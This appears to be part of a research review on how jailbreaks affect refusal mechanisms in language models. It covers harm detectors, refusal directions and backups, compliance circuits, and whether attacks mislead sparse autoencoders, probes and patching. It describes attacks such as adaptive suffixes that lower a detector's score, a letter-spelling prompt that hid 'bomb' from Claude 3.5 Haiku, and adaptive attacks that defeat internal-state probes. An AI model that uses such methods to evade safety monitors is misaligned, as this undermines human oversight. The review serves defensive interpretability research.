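| Mistral-7B, suffix | 55.4% | 3.5% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B, AutoDAN | 96.8% | 1.2% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, suffix | 11.7% | 14.6% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDAN | 45.6% | 0.0% | 100% |

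In most of these combinations, the activations still marked the request as harmful when the model complied. The suffix result for Llama-3.1-8B can't show whether this happened, because the attacks succeeded less often than the detector failed, so the detector could have missed every successful attack. The AutoDAN results may partly reflect prompt length, since SALO keeps the strongest response it finds anywhere in the prompt and a long prompt offers more chances for one. Testing SALO on long harmless prompts in the same style would show how much of the detection comes from harm.

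SALO, unlike the detector built from attention heads, was tested against an attack aimed at it. For 70 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers searched for suffixes that would both produce a harmful answer and lower the detector's score. Detection fell from 98.6% to 84.3%, but harmful answers also fell, from 25.7% to 7.0%. Only one harmful answer escaped detection, a review of a product the writer had never tried. In other cases that evaded the detector, the suffix had garbled the request so badly that the model could no longer parse it.

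Hu and colleagues infer that an attacker can't remove the signal without destroying the harmful meaning. One small experiment can't establish this, especially as it prioritised evasion over getting harmful answers. A search that weighted the two goals differently might have found suffixes that achieve both.

### When the harm doesn't register

Every detector of this kind depends on the model forming a harm signal. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that requests in an encoding such as Base64, which turns text into unreadable characters, may not trigger the refusal trajectory if the model fails to decode them. But a model that can't decode a request at all can't answer it usefully, so the greater risk comes from requests that the model can follow step by step before their harmful meaning becomes clear.

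Lindsey and colleagues describe a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the word "bomb" never appears in the prompt. The model has to assemble the word from the letters of other words and then explain how to make a bomb. Haiku refuses immediately when asked directly, but here it spelled out "bomb" and wrote a sentence of instructions before refusing.

The attribution graph suggests that the refusal came late because the model didn't combine the letters into the concept of a bomb before it had written the word. Separate pathways each carried one letter from the prompt to the answer. When the answer began, nothing had yet triggered the chain of features that leads from the word "bomb" to a refusal when the model is asked directly.

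Once the word was in the answer, the model could read it like any other text, yet it went on to give instructions. In a plain-language summary of the research, Anthropic attributes this partly to features that favour grammatical and consistent text, which kept the model going until the end of the sentence. The model then refused at the start of the next sentence.

The model therefore failed in two different ways during the answer. At the beginning, the parts of the model that produce refusal may have been working normally but received no sign of harm, so the refusal-direction explanation predicts a weak refusal signal and compliance. A few words later, the harmful meaning was available, but the model still complied for the rest of the sentence. Measuring harm recognition at the end of the prompt, as Zhao and colleagues do, would probably miss the danger, while measuring it during the answer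 might catch it. The evidence comes from one prompt and from graphs of a simplified replacement model, so it shows that a jailbreak can work this way but not how often disguised requests do.

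## Do parts outside the documented circuit decide the outcome?

Parts outside the documented circuit can affect whether a model refuses, but most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers disabled components, not from jailbreaks. The documented circuit could omit backup components that activate only when something suppresses the main ones, which could let the model refuse despite a weak refusal signal. The model could also comply despite a strong signal if the circuit omits a separate route to a compliant answer.

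A circuit that explains refusal well on plain requests may not be the only part of the model that can produce it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu took the 3,000 highest-scoring edges leading to the refusal direction in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested them on 64 new harmful requests. The model refused 93.8% of the requests normally and 95.3% when only these edges kept their ordinary values. When the researchers ablated the edges instead, the model still refused 20.3%, compared with 6.3% when they removed the refusal direction itself. The edges were therefore enough to produce refusal, but other parts of the model sometimes produced it without them.

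Plain requests may not reveal a backup component, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main components write a signal $a$, the backup writes $b = \max(0,\, 8 - a)$, and the model refuses when $a + b$ is above 5. On a plain request $a$ is 10, so the backup writes 0 and a circuit without it matches the model exactly. If an attack lowers $a$ to 3, that circuit predicts compliance, but the backup adds 5 and the model refuses.

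### Cones of refusal directions

Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction from averages. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead used gradient descent to find directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They started with a random vector and adjusted it until removing it made the model answer harmful requests and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They also penalised any vector whose removal changed the answers to harmless requests.

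They then extended the search from single vectors to cones. A cone contains every direction that results from mixing a few perpendicular basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ in amounts that are never negative:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

In two dimensions, this is the quarter of the plane between two perpendicular vectors. Negative amounts would allow vectors that point away from refusal. During the search, the researchers scored the basis vectors and random mixtures of them by the same criteria as before, and made the basis vectors perpendicular again after every step.

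To test a finished cone, they drew 256 directions from it and removed each in turn. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although more of the sampled directions had little effect in cones with more dimensions. Larger Qwen 2.5 models supported larger cones, perhaps only because their residual streams are wider (5,120 numbers per token in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model).

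### When are two directions independent?

A cone doesn't by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms, because perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors, removing $v$ from an activation $x$ leaves the amount along $r$ unchanged:

$$r^{\top}(x - v v^{\top}x) = r^{\top}x.$$

This holds only at the layer where the removal happens. Later layers receive the altered activation and may therefore write less along $r$. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the original one and found that removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

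They therefore proposed a stricter standard, called representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if, at every layer $l$,

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{\mu}, \lambda\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{\lambda}, \mu\big),$$

where $\tilde{x}_{\mu}$ is the residual stream in a run with $\mu$ removed throughout. In other words, removing one direction doesn't change how strongly the activations point along the other.

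The researchers trained a series of directions, each meant to come close to this standard with respect to the original direction and all earlier ones. Several raised attack success well above the level reached with a random vector, though later ones had less effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several at once worked better than removing one, and removing four or more worked better than removing the original direction. Removing several original-style directions from different layers brought no such gain, which suggests that the new directions capture different aspects of refusal.

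Removing an independent direction in Gemma 2 2B barely affected the original refusal direction, so the model can comply with some harmful requests while its usual refusal signal looks normal. This would count against the refusal-direction explanation if a jailbreak had caused it, but here the cause was an intervention on the model.

To test whether a prompt could weaken one of these directions, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for adversarial suffixes that would weaken the first independent direction and make the model begin its reply agreeably. The suffixes weakened the direction substantially and succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing it did. But because the search also favored agreeable openings, the suffixes may also have weakened the original direction. And because the researchers targeted the independent direction, the result doesn't show that ordinary jailbreaks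 affect it.

The new directions may also be less distinct than they seem. The researchers trained them all towards the same target answers, which they generated by removing or adding the original direction. They acknowledge that these shared targets may keep the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They also enforced independence only at the last token, so the directions could still interact at earlier tokens.

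### Different directions, similar effects

Different directions can have nearly the same effect on refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 directions, each computed from a different kind of refusal or non-compliance, such as declining hate speech or asking for missing information. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, most pairs had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet adding any one of the directions made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the balance between the two was similar for every direction, as if they all adjusted the same overall tendency to refuse.

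Removing the safety direction gave a less uniform result. The models mostly stopped refusing on safety grounds, but they still refused requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities, at rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. Removal is a better test for separate parts than adding a direction, because a strong enough push along any refusal-related direction may reach the same later components. The remaining refusals had little to do with harm, so they aren't evidence of a second safety mechanism that an attacker would need to overcome.

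Some components may affect how a model refuses more than whether it does. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B-IT into several components. Ablating one of them at layer 31 reduced formal refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75%. Another 15% of the answers were deflections, which change the subject or the framing, and only 10% were neither. Detecting refusals by phrase matching would count the deflections as compliance and so exaggerate the component's importance.

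None of these directions is a backup like those in the invented example. A backup would keep the model refusing, but removing a single effective direction from a cone makes it answer many harmful requests. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train backups into a model. The method finds a direction whose removal disables refusal, removes it together with all those found earlier, and trains the model to refuse anyway. It repeats this process so that refusal no longer depends on one direction. Ordinary models seem to have little protection of this kind, since removing one direction often stops refusal.

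### Shared work between components

The components that write a single direction could also be redundant. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) tested this on plain harmful requests in four models, the largest with 24 billion parameters. They removed the refusal direction from the outputs of individual attention and MLP layers and left the rest of the residual stream alone. They started with every component before a chosen layer, then dropped the least useful ones from the edited set until dropping another would have lowered attack success by more than five percentage points.

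The table gives attack success as a share of the success the researchers got by removing the direction from the whole residual stream at the chosen layer.

| Model | Components selected | Effect of removal from selected components | Effect of removal from all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 48.1% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 37.9% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 28.6% | 100.5% | 17.8% |
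| Qwen3-4B | 28.2% | 90.9% | 34.6% |

In Gemma and Phi, the components outside the selected set hardly mattered. In Mistral and Qwen, intervening only on those other components still had some effect, and Siu and colleagues suggest that these models encode refusal more redundantly. But true backups would have kept the models refusing when the selected components stopped writing the direction, and the other components mostly didn't do that. The numbers fit better with many components contributing to one total, which becomes too low to produce refusal for some requests when enough of them drop out.

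### Features that stay dormant

The most direct evidence for backups comes from *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, which searched Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-IT for sparse-autoencoder features whose ablation makes the models comply with 861 harmful requests. The researchers first computed a refusal direction and collected the features in each layer that were closest to it in direction. They increased the number of ablated features until the model gave a harmful answer, up to a limit for each model.

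The second stage pruned this list. Since refusals often begin with "I", the researchers used the probability of that word as a quick measure of refusal. They spared five features at a time from ablation and kept a group only if sparing it changed the probability by more than a set proportion. This left 110 different features across all requests in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Ablating the features selected for each request made Llama comply 70% of the time and Gemma 33%.

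For the third stage, they used a factorization machine, a model that predicts an outcome from single features and from pairs:

$$\hat{y}(x) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \langle v_i, v_j\rangle\, x_i x_j.$$

Here $x_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, and the last term lets two features matter jointly even if neither matters much alone. The researchers fitted the equation to harmful and harmless prompts and looked for features whose vectors $v$ resembled those of features already on the list. This extended the list to 556 features in Llama and 2,702 in Gemma, but the success rate of ablation fell to 57% and 31%. Ablating more features therefore doesn't necessarily strengthen the effect.

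In Llama, the new features seem to act largely through the ones already found, rather than through a separate route to refusal. Ablating only the new features produced compliance in 330 of 372 cases, but it also switched off an average of 12% of the active features from the second stage and reduced activity in the rest by 81%. In Gemma, ablating only the new features produced compliance in only 8 cases.

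The researchers found the dormant features by checking whether the features from the second stage were active on the requests for which they seemed critical. In Llama, 77 were inactive, and in Gemma, 1,656 were. Setting an inactive feature to zero should change nothing, so the researchers repeated the ablation on only the active features. Compliance dropped from about 600 requests to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. They conclude that ablating the active features activates the dormant ones, which then help to restore refusal. Researchers call such compensation the hydra effect.

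They confirmed that many dormant features became active once the others were ablated, and that forcing some of these dormant features on made Gemma describe meditation as harmful or refuse to discuss it. In a control, ablating the same number of random active features produced 5 cases of compliance in Gemma and none in Llama. A closer control for the dormant features would ablate the active features together with randomly chosen inactive ones.

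It is less clear that a jailbreak could activate these features. In Llama, 74% of them became active on tokens that frame the conversation, and about 97% of those did so on the marker that opens the text. No text comes before that marker, so its activations are the same for every prompt. The features became active there because the researchers' ablation also changed the marker's activations, which a prompt cannot do. Any backup that works only at the opening marker would therefore stay inactive during a jailbreak. In Gemma, the features became active on a wider range of tokens, so a prompt could plausibly activate them too, but the researchers left jailbreak prompts to future work.

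If these backups respond to jailbreaks, they make the model safer than its documented circuit suggests. They could explain why some attacks fail despite weakening the main features, but not why others succeed.

### A circuit for saying yes

Researchers can also start with successful jailbreaks and look for the components that produce compliance. In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues did this for adversarial suffixes on Llama-2-7B-chat. They looked for the edges that lead the model to begin its answer with "Sure", using 100 attacked prompts to find each circuit and 50 to test it.

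The first of their two methods, edge attribution patching, estimates how much the loss $L$ would change if an edge's value $e$ were replaced by $e'$:

$$\Delta L \approx (e' - e)^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}.$$

Attribution patching, with $e'$ set to zero, kept the edges with the largest estimates. Subnetwork probing minimises the mismatch with the desired output plus a penalty for the number of edges. It selects edges together, whereas attribution patching scores them separately and can miss those that matter only in combination. That may be why only subnetwork probing found faithful circuits with fewer than 10% of the model's 1,592,881 edges.

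The researchers then removed a probing circuit with 5% of the edges while the model generated its first token, and used the full model to generate the rest of the response. As a baseline, they replaced the first token with a random one.

| Share of attacked prompts refused | Hacking and stealing | Broader harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Random first token | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Circuit trained on one answer token removed | 0.36 | 0.54 |
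| Circuit trained on three answer tokens removed | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Mehrbod and colleagues report that removing such circuits can cut attack success by up to 80%. But a random first token already led to refusal in about three cases out of ten, so part of the benefit comes from keeping the answer from starting with "Sure". On hacking and stealing, the difference between 0.28 and 0.36 is only 4 of 50 prompts. The larger gap for the broader requests is better evidence, although the ablated model often produced the same few tokens, and it produced nonsense when used for the whole answer. Removing the same number of random edges would show how much of the effect is specific to the circuit.

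The circuit also may not be specific to jailbreaks. Llama-2 begins many harmless answers agreeably too, and the researchers didn't test whether removing the circuit affects those. If it does, the attack may have activated the components Llama-2 normally uses to agree, after refusal failed to develop. The researchers also didn't compare the circuit with one found on ordinary refusals, so the result doesn't show that the attack bypasses the refusal circuit.

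### Do successful attacks reroute the computation?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) claim that jailbreaks do take such a route. They drew attribution graphs for 30 pairs of prompts to Llama-2-7B-chat, one attacked and one not, using sparse features that imitate the MLP layers. They matched similar features in the two graphs and measured how much the strongest paths in the unattacked graph changed. The strength $A(p; x)$ of a path $p$ on prompt $x$ is the product of its edge weights, and the rerouting score is

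$$R(p) = \frac{|A(p;\tilde{x}) - A(p;x)|}{A(p;x) + \epsilon},$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the attacked prompt and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. They averaged the score over up to 20 paths. The other three measures were the share of features without a match, the number that weakened by more than half and the number that newly appeared.

Only 4 of the 30 attacks succeeded.

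| Measure | Correlation with success | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features without a match | 0.210 | 0.010 to 0.483 | 0.264 |
| Weakened features | -0.127 | -0.227 to -0.003 | 0.503 |
| New features | 0.163 | -0.070 to 0.605 | 0.389 |
| Path rerouting | 0.461 | 0.189 to 0.722 | 0.010 |

Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful attacks route around safety mechanisms instead of suppressing them. They write that rerouting is the only measure whose interval excludes zero, but two of the other intervals also narrowly exclude zero. These intervals come from resampling the pairs, which is unreliable with so few successes.

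The main problem is that the unattacked prompts were harmless requests, often on a different topic. One pair consists of a request to explain photosynthesis and an instruction to ignore all training. Any difference between the graphs could come from the topic, the harmful content or the attack. The comparison also can't show whether an attack suppresses refusal, because a model is unlikely to refuse a harmless request anyway. In 23 of the 30 pairs, no feature counted as weakened. The right baseline would have been the same harmful request without the attack.

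All four successes came from attacks that moved from a harmless topic to a related harmful one. Among the 11 such attacks, the successes had rerouting scores of at least 0.88 and the failures at most 0.67. Chance is an unlikely explanation within this group, because if rerouting were unrelated to success, the four successes would take the top four places only once in 330 times. However, the researchers added one of the successes to the group after a keyword rule had classified it differently. With only four successes, the labels also matter a great deal, and two of the answers open in a way that could lead to a refusal, although Wagle and colleagues report that both continue with technical content.

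An appendix adds 500 pairs, with 42 successful attacks, but these can't confirm the correlation because every pair has a rerouting score of zero. The prompts in each pair were on unrelated topics, so their graphs shared no paths to compare, and the researchers treat the score as undefined in such cases. A score of zero can therefore mean either that two prompts have nothing in common or that the model processes them identically.

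The result also depends on which layers the graphs include. The main analysis covers only layers 0 to 5, before the middle layers where the refusal direction usually emerges. When the researchers extended it to layer 15, the correlation fell to 0.213 (p = 0.258), and the new scores for the 30 pairs were essentially unrelated to the old ones. They attribute this to poorly reconstructed features in the added layers and regard the original layers as reliable. But they also report that the features explain only 21% of the variance in layer 3 and 44% in layer 5. The edges connect features only at the same token position, so the paths can't show attention carrying information from one token to another.

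The attempted repairs don't support rerouting either. For each of the four successful attacks, Wagle and colleagues ablated the three most active new features, and refusal never returned. They infer that the attacks spread their effects over many redundant features. However, one attack had only three new features, and ablating all of them still didn't restore refusal, so the new features they found were probably not what made the model comply in that case. Their abstract mentions several models and interventions that improve robustness, but they report attacks and repairs on only one model, and none of the repairs worked.

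*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) also infers "targeted rerouting of attention" by comparing average attention maps for benign and jailbreak prompts in three instruction-tuned models. Again, the prompts differ in more than the attack, so the comparison can't isolate the attack's effect. It also doesn't show that the change in attention causes compliance.

### How much room is left for another route?

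The best evidence on rerouting still comes from Yu and colleagues, who reset the refusal signal and stopped most of the previously successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. A separate route is therefore most plausible for the attacks that still succeeded. Researchers could test those attacks for one by copying activations outside the known circuit from a run without the attack into the attacked run and checking whether refusal returns.

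The evidence for backups is stronger. Ablation experiments in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B show that dormant features can affect refusal, but their role in jailbreaks is still an inference. Researchers could test this on failed attacks in which the model refuses despite a weak signal. If ablating the newly active features in those runs makes the model comply, those features are acting as backups against a real attack.

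## Can an attack mislead the tools used to read the model?

An attack can mislead some of the tools used to read the model, and sparse autoencoders seem easier to mislead than simple probes. Much of the evidence on jailbreaks comes from changes in these tools' readings under attack. Such a change can occur because the model is computing something different or because the tool no longer measures what it measured on plain requests.

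As an invented example, suppose a model refuses when an internal quantity $a$ is above 5. Another quantity, $b$, responds to the blunt wording typical of plain harmful requests but doesn't affect refusal. Both are 10 on plain harmful requests and 0 on plain harmless ones. A probe trained on those requests can't tell $a$ from $b$, so it might use their average.

| Prompt (invented numbers) | $a$ | $b$ | Probe reading |
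|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Attack that weakens the refusal computation | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Attack that only changes the wording | 10 | 2 | 6 |

The probe's reading falls from 10 to 6 under both attacks. A researcher could tell the attacks apart by the model's answers if the one that only changes the wording failed. But if that attack also succeeds, by acting on something later in the model, the researcher would wrongly attribute its success to a weaker refusal computation. The refusal direction could mix quantities in this way too, since it is also derived only from plain requests.

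### One changed word and a different set of features

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how much replacing or adding a single token in a text can change the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. They used Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B, with short texts that included harmful requests, news headlines and film reviews.

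A sparse autoencoder computes its features $z$ from the model's activation $h$:

$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where $\phi$ sets most of the values to zero. To compare two texts, the researchers took the $k$ most active features for each, $I_k(z)$ and $I_k(z')$, and measured the share they had in common:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|I_k(z)\cap I_k(z')|}{k}.$$

In Gemma2-9B, edits chosen to disrupt the reading reduced the overlap with the original text to about 20% to 30%. Edits chosen to imitate an unrelated text nearly doubled the overlap with that text. When the original text was a harmful request, the unrelated text was harmless, so changing one token made the harmful request look more like a harmless one. The researchers could also switch off about 90% of the individual features they targeted.

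They then checked whether the models' own activations had changed as much. For each set of texts, they trained a linear probe to detect a broad property, such as whether a request was harmful. The share of texts in which the probe missed the property rose by at most 4.5 percentage points after the edits. For harmful requests, it rose by 2.3 points in Gemma2-2B and 0.8 in Gemma2-9B, but did not rise in Llama3-8B. The researchers also read the models' summaries of the texts, which rarely reflected the edited token.

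These checks show that a broad property remained readable while the list of features changed a lot, but they don't show that the model was unaffected. The activations must have changed somewhat, because they are the autoencoder's only input. The researchers also didn't measure whether the models still refused the harmful requests. Part of the sensitivity may come from the cut-off in $\phi$. If a feature counts as active above 1, a fall from 1.05 to 0.95 removes it from the list, although its value changed by less than 10%.

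Ordinary rewording also changed the list of features. When Li and colleagues had another language model replace one word with a synonym, the list's average overlap with the original fell to between 66% and 73%, depending on the model and autoencoder. None of the individual features they tracked switched on or off, so single strong features may be more reliable than the whole list.

A jailbreak can add whole paragraphs to a request, so many features would probably change even if the refusal computation did not. Li and colleagues expect the same weakness in the related features that imitate MLP layers. Wagle and colleagues used those features to infer that attacks reroute the computation. A study that counts new or missing features therefore needs a baseline showing how many change when a request is harmlessly reworded.

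A sparse autoencoder can also give a misleading reading of the refusal direction itself. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) examines vectors that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, as Arditi and colleagues did with the refusal direction. These vectors differ from the activations the autoencoder was designed for. They can also point away from a feature, which may be meaningful, but the autoencoder can't represent this because feature activity can't go below zero. For example, if harmful requests lower the activity of a feature for everyday tasks, the decomposition could miss that drop.

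### The patching illusion

Interventions can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching along a direction can change the output in the expected way even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Their simplest example is a network with an input $x$, three hidden units and an output $y$:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

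Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. The unit $h_1$ also copies the input, but the output does not depend on $h_1$. The unit $h_2$ could affect the output, but it is always zero.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 1 and copies in activations from a run on the input 5. Patching $h_3$ changes the hidden units from $(1,0,1)$ to $(1,0,5)$, and the output becomes 5, as expected. Now suppose the researcher instead patches along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the two units that play no part in the computation. With $h'$ for the activations on the input 5, the result is

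$$h + (v^{\top}h' - v^{\top}h)\,v = (1,0,1) + (2,2,0) = (3,2,1).$$

The output is $2\times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the researcher had patched $h_3$. The patch takes the difference between the two runs from $h_1$, which has no effect on the output, and uses it to change $h_2$, which affects the output but never differs between normal runs. This creates a pathway that the network doesn't otherwise use.

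Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task, where the model must choose the correct one of two names. They used optimisation to find one direction inside the MLP at layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much patching reduced the model's preference for the correct name. Zero means no change, and a value above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

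| What they patched | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of the direction that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | -8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when the researchers removed the part that can't influence the output, and patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model choose the right name. The residual-stream direction passed both checks, although the researchers had to approximate the part that matters there by what three important attention heads read. They even found a more effective MLP direction after replacing that layer's weights with random numbers, so such a direction can exist in a layer that has learned nothing about the task.

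In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". The group, which includes the developers of the optimisation method, regards these results as facts about how networks spread information over many units. They also argue that the check can reject a good direction. In the small network, they split the direction of $h_3$, which is $(0,0,1)$, into $(0,0.4,0.2)$, which affects the output, and $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, which doesn't. Patching along only the first part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so even the unit that carries the signal seems to fail the check.

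That result depends on keeping the shortened vector at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length one, and they expect this to make the discrepancy larger. In this network, rescaling instead brings the output back to 5. It does the same for the misleading direction, because in a network with a single output, a patch can affect that output along only one line. This small network therefore can't be used to test whether the check separates good directions from bad ones.

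Their objections to the GPT-2 results are stronger. Patching the MLP direction switched the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction, and Wu and colleagues regard the lower figure as a failure to find anything relevant. The preference measure can also exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure falls by about 50%, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so a single component can matter without switching the answer.

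The dispute is partly about what counts as a pathway the model normally uses. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in their small network, because rotating the hidden units makes the misleading direction look like the genuine one. Their argument about GPT-2 depends on treating attention heads and MLP layers as meaningful parts of the model.

The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found is less exposed to this problem than a direction inside an MLP. It lies in the residual stream, where every later layer can read it, and it isn't dormant, because it is active on ordinary harmful requests. Directions found by optimising for their effect on refusal, like those of Wollschläger and colleagues, need closer checking.

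The illusion also matters for Yu and colleagues' finding that resetting the refusal signal stops most successful attacks. The refusal direction could contain one part that the attack lowers but that has little to do with refusal, and another that causes refusal but stays the same. Resetting the whole direction might then push the part that causes refusal above its normal level and make the model refuse, even though the attack had worked in some other way. Researchers could test this by identifying the part of the direction that later refusal components respond to and checking whether the attack lowers that part.

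### Probes on unfamiliar prompts

A simpler problem for probes is that attack prompts may differ from the prompts used for training. In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared ordinary linear probes with probes built on sparse-autoencoder features. Both kinds were used to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B IT, whether or not the model refused. The training set of 4,046 prompts included four jailbreaks. The test on unfamiliar data used 3,850 prompts from other collections and two unseen jailbreaks.

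The researchers also included prompts that contain harmful text but ask for something harmless, such as a word count. A probe that only detected harmful words would get these prompts wrong.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The linear probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. Probes using a single sparse-autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data well. Probes using about 20 features fit it well but did noticeably worse on unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

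The autoencoder's output lacked some of the relevant information. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations had an AUROC on unfamiliar data 0.048 lower than one trained on the original activations, or 0.039 lower after the extra training. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that sparse autoencoders had shortcomings as a basis for probes and that simpler methods could match several of their apparent advantages.

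The near-perfect score is partly due to careful preparation of the training data. Smith and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this and other differences in format before training, and think the linear probes would otherwise have relied on them. Two new jailbreaks are also a small sample of what attackers might try.

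In comments on the update, interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the comparison doesn't test whether sparse autoencoders represent concepts well. He expects that even a perfect set of features might not produce probes that work better on unfamiliar data. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a large gap still counts against the autoencoders, either because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model or because the autoencoders failed to find it. Under both views, if a sparse-autoencoder feature for harm stops firing during a jailbreak attack, a linear probe may still detect harm in the same activations.

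Results from 2026 are less encouraging about linear probes and other internal detectors. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes often fail when prompts differ from the training data in ways that matter in real use, especially when the prompts are longer than those used in training. Better probe designs solved the length problem, but probes also needed varied training data to be broadly reliable. Roleplay attacks make prompts longer, so a probe trained on plain requests could fail on them because of length alone.

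*Latent Undertow* (2026) finds that ordinary typos break probes in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. On clean text, these probes separate malicious from benign requests with an AUROC of 99.8%. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests whether a probe's scores and threshold carry over to closely matched harmful and harmless requests, and treats such probes as a way to detect risk rather than to judge context. Attackers can also evade detectors that read internal states by targeting them. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe that blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts blocked none of 300 under an adaptive attack.

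### When a low harm score is informative

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tested whether a harm score predicts which jailbreaks succeed. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each with and without a jailbreak wrapper. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the wrapper raised the share of harmful answers to the harmful requests from 5% to 27%. It also lowered the AUROC for separating harmful from harmless requests from 0.936 to 0.803.

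Scores based on attention usually come from positions that depend on the prompt, so a wrapper can change both what is measured and where. To address this, Luo and colleagues added the same short probe to the system part of every prompt and measured the attention it received from the final token. Adding the probe changed whether the model refused on 7.5% of prompts, so they generated all the answers without it.

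Among the wrapped harmful requests, the 27 successful attacks tended to score lower than the 73 failures. A randomly chosen success had only a 22% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen failure. A filter set to block about 5% of harmless prompts stopped 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% of the successful ones. Other internal measurements showed the same reversal, which also appeared in three target models and seven families of attack.

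This is bad for a filter, but the tool may still be reading the model correctly. If models comply more often with requests that register as less harmful, successful attacks should have lower scores. The same pattern appeared without a wrapper, which suggests that some requests were milder to begin with, though only five plain requests succeeded. The drop in score from the plain to the wrapped version predicted success much less well, with an AUROC of 0.421. Ball and colleagues' harmfulness vector had the same weakness.

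Luo and colleagues also trained a classifier on the outcomes of the attacks. Its AUROC was 0.930 on new requests in familiar wrappers, 0.875 on unfamiliar wrappers, and 0.725 on WildJailbreak, a separate collection. The activations therefore contain information about whether an attack succeeds but, as Kirch and colleagues had found, part of what a classifier learns from one set of attacks doesn't carry over to another.

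### Controls that tell the failures apart

One control is to repeat the measurement or intervention with random directions of equal size. If an attack changes activations as much along a random direction as along the refusal direction, it has probably shifted activations in general. If adding a random vector also restores refusal, the disturbance itself may be responsible. Random vectors can make this test too easy to pass, so some of the control vectors should be differences between activations on harmless prompts, scaled to the same length.

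The size of a response can itself be misleading. Luo and colleagues found that, in three models, their trained probes drew a response at least 16 times as large as random probes of equal length did. Yet the AUROC for harmful intent differed by at most 0.06 between trained and random probes, and on Llama the random probe did better.

In activation patching, copying activations from a plain harmful request into an attacked run may bring back refusal. Researchers should then copy activations from a harmless request into the same layers and token positions as a control. If the model still refuses, copying may have disrupted the attack regardless of content. If it continues to comply coherently, the harmful content of the original activations probably matters. Patching the whole activation as well as the chosen direction would help expose the problem that Makelov and colleagues found.

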